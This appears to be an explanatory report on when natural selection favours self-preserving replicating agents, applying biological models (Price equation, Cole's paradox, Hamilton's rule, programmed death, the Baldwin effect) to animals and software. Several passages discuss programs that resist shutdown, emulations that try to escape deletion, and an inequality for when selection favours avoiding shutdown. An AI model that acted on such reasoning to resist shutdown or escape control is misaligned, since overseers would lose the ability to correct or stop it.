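# When Natural Selection Favours Self-Preserving Agents, With and Without Inherited Learning

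## What selection requires and what an agent can pass on

Natural selection changes a population when some members leave more descendants than others and those descendants resemble them. Charles Darwin worked it out for plants and animals, but the logic applies to anything that multiplies. A replicating agent is a system that acts in the world and leaves copies or offspring, whether or not it makes them itself. Examples include a bird, a computer program, and a settlement that founds other settlements.

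Many agents act to preserve themselves. Animals flee, hide and store food, even though this takes time and energy. Biologists explain this behaviour by selection, because ancestors that protected themselves less left fewer offspring. How far this explanation applies to other agents depends on what selection requires and what an agent passes on to its copies. A program can pass on everything it has learned, while a young bird inherits a body plan and some instincts and must learn much of the rest.

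### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual statement of what selection needs comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ (variation). Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will evolve.

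The list does not include genes. Lewontin pointed out that selection would work the same way whether the resemblance came from chromosomes, other material in the cell or culture. Selection also does not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other.

Philosophers have since refined the wording. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, observes that fitness, meaning an agent's expected contribution to the next generation, need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more young and height runs in families, average height will rise, even if height does not affect anyone's success in the following generation. He also shows that counting offspring can mislead when types reproduce at different speeds. Suppose that every individual splits into two,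 type A every day and type B every second day. Each individual leaves two offspring, but A takes over. The types differ in their growth factor (λ), the number by which a type's population multiplies in one period, which is 2 per day for A and about 1.41 for B.

A more awkward case, which Godfrey-Smith takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon, satisfies all three conditions but produces no evolution. The trait is wealth. Rich individuals have more children, and rich parents have richer children than poor parents do. But children also tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents, and in Brandon's example this loss exactly cancels the advantage of the rich, so the population looks the same in each generation. Predicting whether a population will evolve therefore requires knowing how much of a trait is lost between parent and child, as well as whether offspring resemble their parents.

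### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price found a way to keep the two effects apart. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, announced a mathematical treatment of selection in general, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives its full form in a few lines. In words: the change in a population's average trait is the sum of a selection term, which records whether agents with more of the trait leave more descendants, and a transmission term, which records how far descendants differ from the agents they came from. In symbols:

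w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an agent's trait value and w is its fitness. A bar marks an average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait over one generation. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when the two rise together. Δz is the difference between an agent's trait and the average trait of its descendants, and E(w Δz) averages that difference over all agents, giving more weight to those with more descendants.

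The derivation only splits the total change in the average trait into two parts. Let q be the share of the population that a type makes up, q′ the share of the next generation that descends from it, and z its trait value. The total change is then Σ(Δq)z + Σq′(Δz). The first sum is the change due to shifting shares, with traits held fixed. The second is the change in the traits themselves, weighted by the new shares.

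In a hypothetical population of software agents that can learn, every agent has the same design, which on its own lets an agent avoid 20 per cent of hazards. Half the agents have learned from an early scare and now avoid 80 per cent. The share of hazards avoided, z, is therefore 0.8 for the cautious agents, 0.2 for the careless ones, and 0.5 on average. Each cautious agent leaves three copies and each careless agent leaves one, so average fitness is 2.

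The covariance is the average of w times z (1.3) minus the product of the two averages (1.0), or 0.3. Dividing by the average fitness of 2 gives a selection term of +0.15. The transmission term depends on how much of the learned caution the copies receive.

| Share of learned caution that copies receive | Selection term | Transmission term | Average caution of the new copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.15 | −0.45 | 0.20 |
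| Half | +0.15 | −0.225 | 0.425 |
| Two thirds | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.50 |
| All | +0.15 | 0 | 0.65 |

Selection is equally strong in every row. It raises the average when agents pass on everything they have learned, but if they pass on none of it, every copy starts again at 0.20, however well the cautious agents did. Some copies will become cautious after scares of their own, but the earlier success of cautious agents doesn't contribute to this. The break-even point of two thirds is specific to this example.

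Frank quotes a complaint by the biologist Martin Nowak and the writer Roger Highfield that the equation is a tautology which people mistake for a model. Frank had called it a tautology himself and does not consider the word an insult. He argues that the equation is an exact identity, and useful because it separates things that people otherwise confuse. But he also grants that it cannot follow a population over many generations without further assumptions. In the example, it takes the three copies and the one copy as given. We need a theory of the particular case to work out why caution is an advantage and whether it will remain one.

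### What passes from an agent to its copies

Learned cognition is the knowledge, skills and habits that an agent acquires during its existence. This report uses cognitive inheritance as a working term for the passing of learned cognition to copies or offspring, which may be absent, partial or complete. The nearest established term is cultural inheritance, but it refers to social learning, and duplicating a file does not really count as social. Even the broad definition of culture in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Evolution* covers only socially learned information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* (2012) finds that biology also has no standard scheme for naming the many forms of non-genetic inheritance.

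Some agents pass on only a design, meaning whatever an agent has before any experience. The German biologist August Weismann gave the classic account of why animals would be like this. In 1893 he proposed that heredity runs through a special substance, the germ plasm, which reproductive cells keep intact and body cells have only in part. Changes in the body could then never reach the offspring, so a blacksmith's children would not inherit the muscles he built through work.

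*What Is Lost in the Weismann Barrier?* (Bline, Le Goff and Allard, 2020) describes how other biologists almost universally rejected Weismann's germ plasm but kept his conclusion, which later textbooks turned into a barrier between the body and the germ line, the line of cells that leads to eggs and sperm. Some effects of a parent's life do cross this barrier. In mice, a father's high-fat diet alters small RNA molecules in the sperm, and injecting those molecules into fertilised eggs is enough to disturb the offspring's metabolism. In roundworms, signals from neurons change the small RNAs that enter the germ line, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *Worms that can change their evolutionary fate*. In such cases the parent passes on a setting of gene activity, which is far less than everything an animal can learn.

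The common cuckoo passes on only, or almost only, its design. It lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves those birds to raise its young, so the young have no chance to learn from it. Similarly, when engineers train a neural network from scratch, its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start at random, and nothing that an earlier network learned carries over directly. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) notes that developers still reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked well, and that this inheritance is enough to make one generation resemble the last.

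Other agents pass on some of their learning by teaching or by example. Blue tits and great tits in Britain learned to open milk bottles, and the habit spread as birds came across opened bottles or fed alongside experienced birds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, an animal has to display a behaviour before another can learn it, a limit that genes do not have.

In software, The Decoder's *Artificial Generational Intelligence* describes an experiment that trained each generation of agents from scratch but let them watch the previous generation at work. One task was to find the shortest route between several cities while seeing only a small part of the map. Agents that could build on their predecessors beat agents that learned within a single lifetime, given the same total amount of experience. Engineers can also transplant part of what an agent has learned directly into a new one.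 *Genes in Intelligent Agents* (2023) compared newborn agents with random weights to newborns that received fragments of earlier agents' networks. Those with inherited fragments earned higher rewards on the four obstacle courses that had produced the fragments and on four new ones.

Partial inheritance can be a deliberate design choice. *Recursively Self-Improving Electromagnetic Spectrum Agents* (2026), a design proposal for agents that work with the radio spectrum, recommends it. Under this proposal, agents would keep an understanding of how a problem arises, since that may still hold in new conditions, but recheck the exact settings that once solved it, since those may not.

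In the most extreme case, an agent starts with everything its predecessor had learned. This is routine in software, because a trained network is a file, and copying the file copies whatever training put into it. If the agent also keeps notes or a memory store, those are copied too.

Biology has no equally clear case. Single cells come closest, because a cell that divides has no separate germ line. When experimenters surgically altered the hair-like structures on the surface of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, its descendants inherited the alteration. This state was acquired, but it is hard to call it learned. Among animals with brains, the candidate is the planarian flatworm, which can reproduce by splitting in two, with each half regrowing what is missing. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* (Neuhof, Levin and Rechavi, 2016) hypothesises that information from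 the parent's life could persist in both halves.

The evidence that flatworms remember their training after regrowing a head is weak. Such claims date back to work in the 1950s, but Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, could not get the worms to learn at all. They paired light with electric shock, following a 1967 protocol in which responses to the light had risen by about 1.4 per block of trials. In their worms the responses did not rise. Other kinds of training may work better. *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria* describes an experiment in which six worms were trained with sugar as a reward and cut in two, and the regrown animals were tested a week later, but six worms are too few to settle the dispute.

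Where an agent falls in this scheme depends partly on when its existence is taken to begin. If it begins at the start of training, a network's weights are learned cognition. The weights look more like a design if it begins when a company deploys the finished network, and then only later notes and adjustments count as learned. Either choice is workable, but an argument that switches between them will go wrong. All these agents meet Lewontin's heredity condition, since any resemblance between generations satisfies it, but they differ in which traits the resemblance covers.

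### What self-preservation preserves

The word "self" is also ambiguous. A behaviour may protect a single agent, its lineage (the agent and all its descendants) or its whole type, meaning every agent with the same design or trait. If an operator deletes one of a thousand running copies of a program, and that copy has made no copies of its own, its lineage ends too, but the type loses only a thousandth of its members. If all thousand share a flaw that lets one attack disable them together, that attack can eliminate the type, even if each agent has guarded itself well against ordinary accidents.

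A lineage can also flourish while the type that founded it vanishes. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers programs that write their own successors, which may have little in common with their parents after a single generation. In his model, a program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants produce successful descendants, and its immediate fitness is a poor guide to that success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes the philosopher David Hull's related distinction between the "interactors" that selection acts on, such as individual organisms, and what evolves as a result, which is usually a lineage.

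A trait that helps a gene spread can be ruinous for the individual or the population. Lewontin describes gene variants in house mice that get into more than their share of successful sperm. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, and a small population goes extinct if a variant that causes sterility takes over. A parent that risks its life so that more of its young survive is a milder case of the same trade-off.

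Selection doesn't require an agent to want descendants. In *The Nature of Selection*, an essay written around 1971 and published in 1995, Price asked for a definition of selection that leaves out preferences and decisions, so that it would cover crystals growing in a solution as well as animals breeding. Lewontin's simplest example is a test tube of replicating RNA. When experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the ordinary strain took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0, so the mutant spreads under those conditions.

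The same holds for agents that do have wants, because the wants that selection favours need not be about reproduction. Hendrycks gives the example of a male lion that kills a rival's cubs, which lets him mate sooner and leave more young even though he has no concept of fitness. As part of a disputed argument that natural selection will shape AI systems, Hendrycks says that they too could come to behave as though they were maximising their fitness without intending to. A program that resists shutdown, for whatever reason, stays in use longer and may leave more copies than one that does not, even if neither represents copying in any way. The program only has to pass the resistance on to its copies and not deter whoever makes them.

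## When an agent's own survival matters less than its copies

An agent that survives the year adds one to next year's population, and so does each of its surviving copies. Selection favours self-preservation only to the extent that it raises a type's growth factor, and an agent can sometimes raise that factor more by dying than by surviving.

Suppose that an observer counts a population once a year, just before it breeds. Each adult then produces B offspring. The adult survives until the next count with probability s, and each of its offspring with probability c, by which time they are adults too. The type's growth factor is

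λ = s + cB

Selection depends on the sum of an agent's chance of survival and the expected number of its offspring that reach adulthood. Suppose hiding from hawks raises a bird's survival from 0.5 to 0.6 but means it produces one fewer egg. Birds that hide will spread if fewer than one egg in ten yields an adult, and dwindle if more do. In general, selection favours self-preservation that adds Δs to survival and reduces the number of offspring by ΔB when Δs > cΔB, where c is the fraction of offspring that reach adulthood.

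### Cole's paradox

Biologists call a species semelparous if its members breed once and die, as Pacific salmon do, and iteroparous if they can breed repeatedly. In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole compared the two strategies and reached the seemingly absurd conclusion that nearly all species should breed once and die. *The continuum between semelparity and iteroparity* explains that a plant that dies after seeding needs only one more seed to keep up with a plant that lives on, because the extra seed replaces the parent. A plant that makes hundreds of seeds can easily make one more, while surviving a winter takes a lot of resources. Yet Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, found reports of semelparity in only about 5,000 of the million or so named animal species.

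Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, resolved the paradox by adding mortality. Cole's calculation had left it out, which made a seed as good as an established plant. With mortality included, the type that lives on has λ = s + cB. A type that dies after producing B′ offspring has λ = cB′. The two grow equally fast when

B′ = B + s/c

So the type that dies needs s/c extra offspring, and Cole's answer of one is the special case in which adults and young survive equally well. If an adult survives with probability 0.9 and a seedling with probability 0.1, the type that dies needs nine extra seeds. If the seedling's probability is also 0.9, it needs one. The number doesn't depend on B, so a fish that lays thousands of eggs can easily produce nine extra young, but an ape can't.

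Researchers have tested such explanations, using statistics that allow for shared ancestry, in only four groups of animals: some marsupials, salmon and their relatives, earwigs, and several spider families. According to Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, the tests support the mortality explanation where females breed only once. These animals are unlikely to survive long after breeding anyway, often because they migrate dangerously far to breed or because food runs out each year.

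Species in which only the males die after mating need another explanation. In some small Australian marsupials, every male dies at about eleven and a half months, at the end of the mating season. The hormonal changes that kill them also let them search for mates and copulate for long periods without eating or sleeping. The comparisons suggest that competition over paternity explains these deaths, an explanation that doesn't require especially dangerous surroundings. In the formula, these males give up s for a large enough gain in B.

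### Programs that are cheap to copy

A program can have a very large B, since copying a file takes little time or money. The survival of any one copy then hardly matters, but only while new copies have somewhere to run.

A hypothetical program makes 100 copies in each period and survives the period with probability 0.9. If there is plenty of spare hardware, a new copy may survive equally well, which would make λ 0.9 + 90, or 90.9. Making the original indestructible would raise λ to 91.0, a gain of about 0.1 per cent. Almost any measure that protected the original but reduced copying would therefore lower λ.

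Now suppose the hardware is full and the population can't grow, so λ is 1. Survivors contribute 0.9 of that and copies contribute 0.1. Each copy has a one in a thousand chance of finding a machine and staying on it, so an agent's 0.9 chance of survival now counts for as much as 900 copies (0.9/0.001). A variant that raised its survival from 0.9 to 0.95 would at first grow by 5 per cent a period. To grow as fast by copying instead, each agent would have to make 50 more copies a period.

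Unrestricted copying also leads quickly to the crowded case. A population that multiplies by 90.9 each period grows from one program to more than a billion in five periods. When copies are easy to make, an individual's survival matters little while the population is expanding, but much more once the expansion ends.

### Why selection against death weakens with age

The formula treats all adults alike. Hamilton (1966), in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection*, worked out how the effect of a death on fitness depends on the age at which it occurs. The calculation starts from an equation that links a type's growth factor to its life history:

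1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x)

Here l(x) is the probability that a newborn is still alive at age x, and m(x) is the number of offspring it has at that age. The factor λ⁻ˣ discounts late offspring, because a later arrival makes up a smaller share of a growing population. The strength of selection against death at a given age is proportional to the part of the sum that comes from later ages. That part equals the whole sum before an agent first breeds, shrinks with each round of breeding, and reaches zero after the last. *Age, stage and senescence in plants* states that selection against death never strengthens with age and weakens steadily after the age of first reproduction.

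*The Rarity of Survival to Old Age Does Not Drive the Evolution of Senescence* shows that selection would weaken with age even if nothing ever died, so the weakening is not explained by the fact that few animals live to be old, as people often claim. If programs never fail and copy themselves once per period, λ is 2. The part of the sum contributed by later copies then halves with each period of age, falling to 1/32 at age five. A flaw that destroyed every program right after its first copy would stop the population growing, but if it struck after the fifth copy, it would only lower λ from 2 to about 1.97.

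A five-period-old program in this example has as many copies still to make as a new one, but selection on traits that act at that age is weak because programs that old are a small part of a growing population. *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing* recounts that Hamilton thought Ronald Fisher and Peter Medawar had confused the number of copies still to come with the strength of selection. Because an old program has as many copies still to make as a young one, the trade-off between saving itself and making another copy is the same for both. Age changes the outcome when a trait is helpful early and harmful late, since selection gives the early effect more weight.

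### The disposable soma

In 1977 the biologist Thomas Kirkwood proposed that organisms age because they limit the energy they put into repair. Keeping the soma (all of the body except the germ line) in perfect order uses energy that could go into growth and offspring. *A unified framework for evolutionary genetic and physiological theories of aging* quotes Kirkwood's suggestion that such accuracy is "a luxury our genes do better to forego". *Can aging be programmed?* (Kowald and Kirkwood, 2016) reports that in mathematical versions of the theory, the best level of maintenance is always below the level that would prevent ageing.

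A toy version shows why. An agent spends a share m of its budget on repair and the rest on offspring. Let its survival be 1 − (1 − m)², so that each further bit of repair helps less than the one before. Let k be the number of surviving offspring that the whole budget would buy. Then

λ = 1 − (1 − m)² + k(1 − m)

λ is greatest when the agent devotes a share m = 1 − k/2 of its budget to repair. If k is 0.4, it should devote 80 per cent to repair, and it survives each period with probability 0.96. If offspring take less of the budget to produce and k is 1.2, the best share falls to 40 per cent and the survival probability to 0.64. When k is 2 or more, the agent should devote nothing to repair. Perfect repair always gives λ = 1, which is lower than the best allocation gives.

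The theory fits software less well than it fits bodies. Checking a file for errors and restoring it from a backup takes very few resources, so repairing the last of the damage may take almost no extra effort. The theory also applies only if the agent has a part it can discard. If a program passes its working memory on to its copies, it also passes on any damage to that memory.

### Sacrifice among identical copies

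So far an agent's death has affected only its own offspring. Hamilton's rule, from earlier work published in 1964, covers effects on others. Selection favours a sacrifice when

relatedness × benefit > cost

Benefit and cost are changes in the number of surviving descendants. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same heritable trait. Relatedness between full siblings is one half in most animals, so selection favours an agent giving up its life for siblings only if it saves more than two of them. Relatedness to an identical copy in a mixed population is 1, so any net gain in surviving descendants is enough for selection to favour the sacrifice.

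Suppose two copies of a design share an overloaded machine, and each has a 0.4 chance of lasting the period. If one shuts down, the other's chance rises to 0.9. On average, 0.8 copies survive if both keep running and 0.9 if one shuts down, so a design does better if its copies can settle which of them should shut down. If the other program is an unrelated competitor, shutting down only loses the design its 0.4 chance of survival. Shutting down must also depend on circumstances or chance, because a design whose copies always destroyed themselves would have no surviving copies to inherit it.

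*Suicidal selection* (Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria, 2019) tested whether benefits to relatives are enough to make self-destruction evolve. The experiments used Avida, a virtual world in which small programs copy themselves with errors and compete for space on a grid. Mutation could give a program an instruction to destroy itself, which worked 5 per cent of the time. When it did, the offspring of relatives within two squares gained a fivefold increase in processing speed. After about 2,000 generations, 12.52 per cent of programs were using the instruction, compared with 0.09 per cent in control runs where self-destruction did not benefit other programs.

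In these runs, a relative was any program that differed in at most three of its 100 instructions. When the experimenters counted every program as a relative, use of the self-destruct instruction fell to 0.05 per cent, because programs that never sacrificed themselves also received the benefit. Vostinar and colleagues had built in perfect recognition of relatives and a very large benefit. The experiment therefore shows that self-destruction can evolve solely because it helps relatives, but gives little evidence of how often it would.

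Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applied similar reasoning to emulations, hypothetical programs that would mimic individual human brains closely enough to do the same work. An operator could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short job, and then delete that copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks shorter than about an hour. Emulations that minded being deleted would try to escape. In an unregulated market, where copying had driven wages down to the price of hardware, even a modest advantage would let lineages willing to be deleted outbid the rest.

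Shulman calls a group of emulations whose members accept this a superorganism. Deleting copies early would also keep the group loyal, because no copy would run long enough for its values to drift. Such a group might accept a war that destroyed 90 per cent of its members if it could replace them afterwards. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a later summary of the argument for a seminar, extends the claim to intelligent programs in general.

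This is an informal argument about technology that does not exist, and it depends on finding emulations that would agree to be deleted. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives being destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere. But that question was about a person's own successor, and an emulation facing deletion would have to see a sibling copy's survival as its own.

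### A model in which limited lifespans win

In these cases somebody nearby benefits at once. Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015), in *Programed Death is Favored by Natural Selection in Spatial Systems*, found that selection can favour a built-in limit on lifespan even when the benefit takes many generations to appear. Their model is a grid on which each square is empty, holds a resource, or holds a consumer living on a resource. Four things can happen in each time step:

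- A resource spreads into a neighbouring empty square, with probability g.
- A consumer reproduces into a neighbouring resource square, with probability p.
- A consumer exhausts its square and dies, with probability v, leaving the square empty.
- A consumer dies of built-in causes, with probability q, leaving the resource behind.

Offspring inherit p and q with small mutations. A consumer's built-in lifespan averages 1/q steps, so a consumer with q = 0 dies only if its food runs out.

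If every consumer faced the average conditions of the whole grid, the type with the lowest value of (v + q)/p would win, and q would fall to zero. But on the simulated grid, q settled above zero for every combination of g and v that the team tried. Longer-lived mutants could outbreed their neighbours for hundreds of generations and still lose eventually, because offspring live next to their parents and a long-lived lineage exhausts the places where its descendants live.

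With g and v both at 0.05, a single consumer whose descendants could evolve built-in death took over a population that lacked it in about 2.5 per cent of trials, compared with about 0.002 per cent for a newcomer without that capacity. In several million trials, no lineage without built-in death displaced a population that had it.

Limited lifespans still evolved when Werfel and colleagues changed the rules of their model in ten ways, such as adding sexual reproduction, gradual ageing and short-range movement. The effect disappeared when offspring could land anywhere on the grid or when resources were unlimited.

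### Objections to programmed death

Kowald and Kirkwood rebuilt the model and got the same result, but they attribute it to the consumers' inability to move. When a consumer dies and leaves its resource behind, the resource can spread to the next square and a relative can follow it, so death lets a family spread towards fresh food. Kowald and Kirkwood then let consumers evolve the ability to move. Movement increased steadily, and q dropped from about 0.13 to about 0.02. When they fixed movement at 50 squares per step, the small q that remained depended on the mutation rate, which suggests that mutation rather than selection was maintaining it.

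This is a serious objection to the claim that programmed death is widespread in nature, since many organisms move. It doesn't refute the model, whose result had already failed to hold under thorough mixing. The two teams mainly disagree about how much mixing is realistic. They also disagree about whether to call the process kin selection, meaning selection through effects on relatives. Kowald and Kirkwood use that label, but Werfel and colleagues had already argued against it in a longer companion paper, *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection* (2015). In their view, kin selection concerns relatives in the same generation or the next, and extending the term to remote descendants would make it another name for evolution.

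The evidence from real animals is mostly unfavourable. In the model, adding deaths from outside causes lowers the built-in death rate, so animals with many predators should age more slowly. One study found this in guppies, but Kowald and Kirkwood, discussing another model with the same implication, list studies of opossums, water fleas, fruit flies, and birds and mammals that suggest the opposite. Werfel and colleagues had questioned the opossum evidence in 2015 because predators kill most mainland opossums before their built-in lifespan can be observed. Kowald and Kirkwood add that screens of many thousands of mutant animals have never found a gene whose loss abolishes ageing. Werfel and colleagues had already answered this older objection in the companion paper, arguing that evolution would have made such a valuable mechanism hard to switch off. This may be true, but it makes the idea difficult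 to test.

Another objection to programmed ageing is that, in some models, sexual reproduction creates cheaters that combine one parent's long life with the other's good genes. This applies less to programs than to animals, because agents that copy themselves whole do not mix genes in this way. Szilágyi, Czárán and colleagues (2023), in *Directional selection coupled with kin selection favors the establishment of senescence*, simulated a population whose environment kept changing, so that older agents became outdated. Ageing evolved with and without sex, but most strongly when agents reproduced by cloning. It did not evolve when the environment changed slowly, or when the candidates to fill an empty space came from random places and so were unrelated.

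Cloning therefore favours limited lifespans, while long-distance copying works against them. A program that can copy itself to any machine on a network is close to the well-mixed case, where dying early frees resources for unrelated agents. Programs that are confined to one operator's cluster and share a budget with their copies are closer to Werfel's grid.

### When selection favours staying alive

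For small effects that add up, one inequality covers most of these cases. Let an act of self-preservation raise an agent's chance of survival by Δs, and let V be the agent's future reproduction relative to that of a new adult. The act costs the agent ΔB offspring, each with survival c, and it costs other agents D survivors, to whom the agent has relatedness r. Selection favours the act when

VΔs > cΔB + rD

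Suppose that V is 1 and that a program can raise its chance of survival by 0.3 by avoiding shutdown. To do so, it must forgo one copy, which would have had a 0.1 chance of lasting, and occupy hardware that would have kept an average of 0.5 other programs running. If the other programs are unrelated, the gain of 0.3 exceeds the loss of 0.1, and selection favours avoiding shutdown. If they are identical copies, the loss is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and selection favours accepting shutdown. Selection also favours accepting shutdown if c, the chance that a new copy lasts, is above 0.3, even when the other programs are unrelated.

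A salmon that has finished spawning has a V of zero, so surviving longer does not help its type. For a program that does not wear out, V stays near 1, as long as deaths are independent and no disaster strikes all the copies together. V can be far above 1 if the agent has learned a lot and its copies must start from nothing.

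## Selection when learning dies with the agent

If copies inherit nothing an agent has learned, that learning is lost when the agent dies. Selection can then act only on the agent's design, meaning what it has before it learns anything. Besides innate drives, such as pulling back from heat, a design can contain an evaluation of outcomes, which determines what results the agent treats as good or bad, and a learning rule, which determines how those results change its behaviour.

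### Innate evaluation

A rat that gets a shock from a lever learns to avoid the lever, but it doesn't have to learn that shocks hurt. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) call the system that judges outcomes as good or bad a motivation system, and argue that part of it must be innate. Learning improves behaviour only if the agent judges some results to be better than others. The agent may have learned to make that judgement, but an earlier judgement must have guided that learning, so the first one must be innate.

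Selection favours the evaluations that lead to the most copies, and these need not be accurate. Batali and Grundy simulated agents with small neural networks in worlds with 16 possible states and four actions. Some populations evolved motivation systems accurate enough to guide learning, but these systems still tended to misrepresent the world systematically, often in ways that made adaptive behaviour more likely. Fear could work similarly, since an agent that overrates a danger may leave more copies than one that judges it correctly, if unnecessary caution does little harm.

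Agents that learn only from rewards for their own wellbeing can stop reproducing and die out. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) put 500 agents on a grid with edible and poisonous plants. Agents died if they ran out of energy, and they learned from rewards based on how much energy each action gained or lost. Because each parent gave a third of its energy to its child, agents learned to stop mating, and the population had almost died out after about 15,000 time steps. The population stayed viable when the experimenters built in a reward for mating that learning could not remove.

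A population that could evolve but not learn died out after about 1,000 steps. Agents could not mate until they were 1,000 steps old, so this result is weak evidence about the power of evolution.

### Lessons that kill

To benefit from learning about a danger through experience, an agent has to survive one encounter with it and then face another. The more often the first encounter is fatal, the less learning can help.

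Suppose an agent will run into a certain danger ten times unless it learns to avoid it. The table gives its chance of surviving every encounter, assuming that an aversion always works and that one encounter is enough to learn it.

| Chance that an encounter kills | No aversion | Aversion learned from the first encounter | Innate aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1 |
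| 90% | Almost 0 | 0.10 | 1 |

Learning is nearly as good as instinct against the mildest danger, but an agent with the instinct is ten times as likely to survive the worst danger as one that must learn.

Selection can produce the instinct because it works through deaths. Out of Control's *Artificial Evolution* describes how the computer scientist David Ackley looked for the least informative teacher possible and chose death. An agent learns nothing from its own death, but if agents without an aversion die more often, designs with one become more common. This takes many deaths over many generations, and the danger has to stay much the same throughout.

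Agents can also learn from the deaths of others. To do so, an agent must witness a death, work out what caused it, and have an innate tendency to treat such events as a warning. If it cannot teach what it learned, the knowledge is lost when it dies, and the next generation must witness more deaths to learn the same thing.

Agents are therefore unprepared for a new danger unless it resembles an old one closely enough to cause pain or alarm. Birds on islands without predatory mammals often had little fear of the rats and cats that people brought. An agent that can reason might foresee a danger that neither it nor its ancestors had met, but it would still need a motive to avoid it.

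This argument supports innate aversions to particular things, but it doesn't establish an innate fear of death itself. An animal that avoids heights, heat and large approaching objects is protected against three common ways of dying, even if it has no idea that it can die.

### The Baldwin effect

Learning can influence which habits become innate even if offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested in 1896 that animals that learn a useful habit survive in greater numbers, which gives selection time to favour variants born with part of the habit. Over many generations, the whole habit might become innate. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

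Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case. Each agent has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. Each connection has its own gene, which either sets it correctly, sets it wrongly, or leaves a switch for the agent to set. The agent sets its switches at random up to 1,000 times, stopping if it finds the correct combination. Its offspring inherit the switches but not the settings it found.

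An agent that succeeds on trial g has fitness

w = 1 + 19(1 − g/1,000)

An agent that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 genes correct has a fitness of 20. Without learning, 19 correct genes are no better than none, so selection cannot favour any agent over another until one with all 20 arises by chance. With learning, an agent that has ten correct genes and ten switches has about a 62 per cent chance of finding the answer within its 1,000 trials. Each further correct gene halves the average number of trials it needs.

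Half the genes in the first generation of 1,000 agents were switches, and the rest were equally likely to be correct or wrong. Only about three agents would have had no wrong genes, and only those could succeed. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, or 20,000 agents, in a problem with more than a million possible combinations. Hinton and Nowlan never saw a population solve the problem without learning.

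However, the switches persisted, with a final share of about 45 per cent according to Houghton. An agent with five switches needs 32 trials on average, which gives it a fitness of 19.4, so being born with the full answer adds little. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, therefore argue that the original simulation showed only selection for the ability to learn. To test the effect itself, they ran the model until every agent had the same genes. The fully innate solution took over in 16.7 per cent of runs with learning, compared with an estimated one in ten million without it.

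In that model, the innate solution was most likely to take over when agents had about 250 trials. With far fewer trials, almost no agents found the solution, and with more, learning it became so easy that having it innately gave little advantage. Griffioen and colleagues saw a related problem in their simulation, where learning kept poorly designed agents alive and so weakened selection against their defects.

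Learning may also be unnecessary for agents that copy themselves whole. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, agents mate, and mating breaks up successful combinations of genes. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, calculated that an infinite population of clones would solve the problem in about 15 generations without learning. But an infinite population contains the complete answer from the start, at a frequency of about one in a trillion, so a population of a thousand clones would almost certainly start without it.

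Santos and colleagues also report that there is no clear evidence of the Baldwin effect in nature. The review *Evolutionary ecology of learning* describes a fruit fly experiment that gave the first direct evidence for a broader claim, that learning can speed up genetic evolution in some circumstances and slow it down in others.

The simulation probably understates the effect for dangerous lessons, because a wrong guess only wastes time. If every wrong guess also carried a 1 per cent chance of death, about 24 per cent of agents with five switches would die before finding the answer. In the original model, five switches reduce fitness by only 3 per cent. Selection for innate knowledge should therefore be strongest where learning is risky but possible. If the first mistake is always fatal, no agent learns the habit, so learning cannot help selection towards it.

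Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, loosely compares the Baldwin effect to the training of language models, which builds what people have learned into the finished system as a kind of innate knowledge. The comparison is weak because training transfers that knowledge directly, while the Baldwin effect depends on selection for genes that reproduce what was learned. Estep's other comparison, to the inheritance of acquired traits, fits better.

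### Inherited goals and learned actions

Hinton and Nowlan's agents recognise the correct setting as soon as they find it. Hinton and Nowlan built in this ability, and they acknowledge that it must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. In 1991 Ackley and Michael Littman published a model in which evaluation could evolve too. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes how the model worked.

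Agents moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. Each had two neural networks. An evaluation network rated the agent's current state, and its weights stayed fixed from birth. An action network chose the next move, and its weights changed with experience. If the rating rose after a move, the agent became more likely to act that way again.

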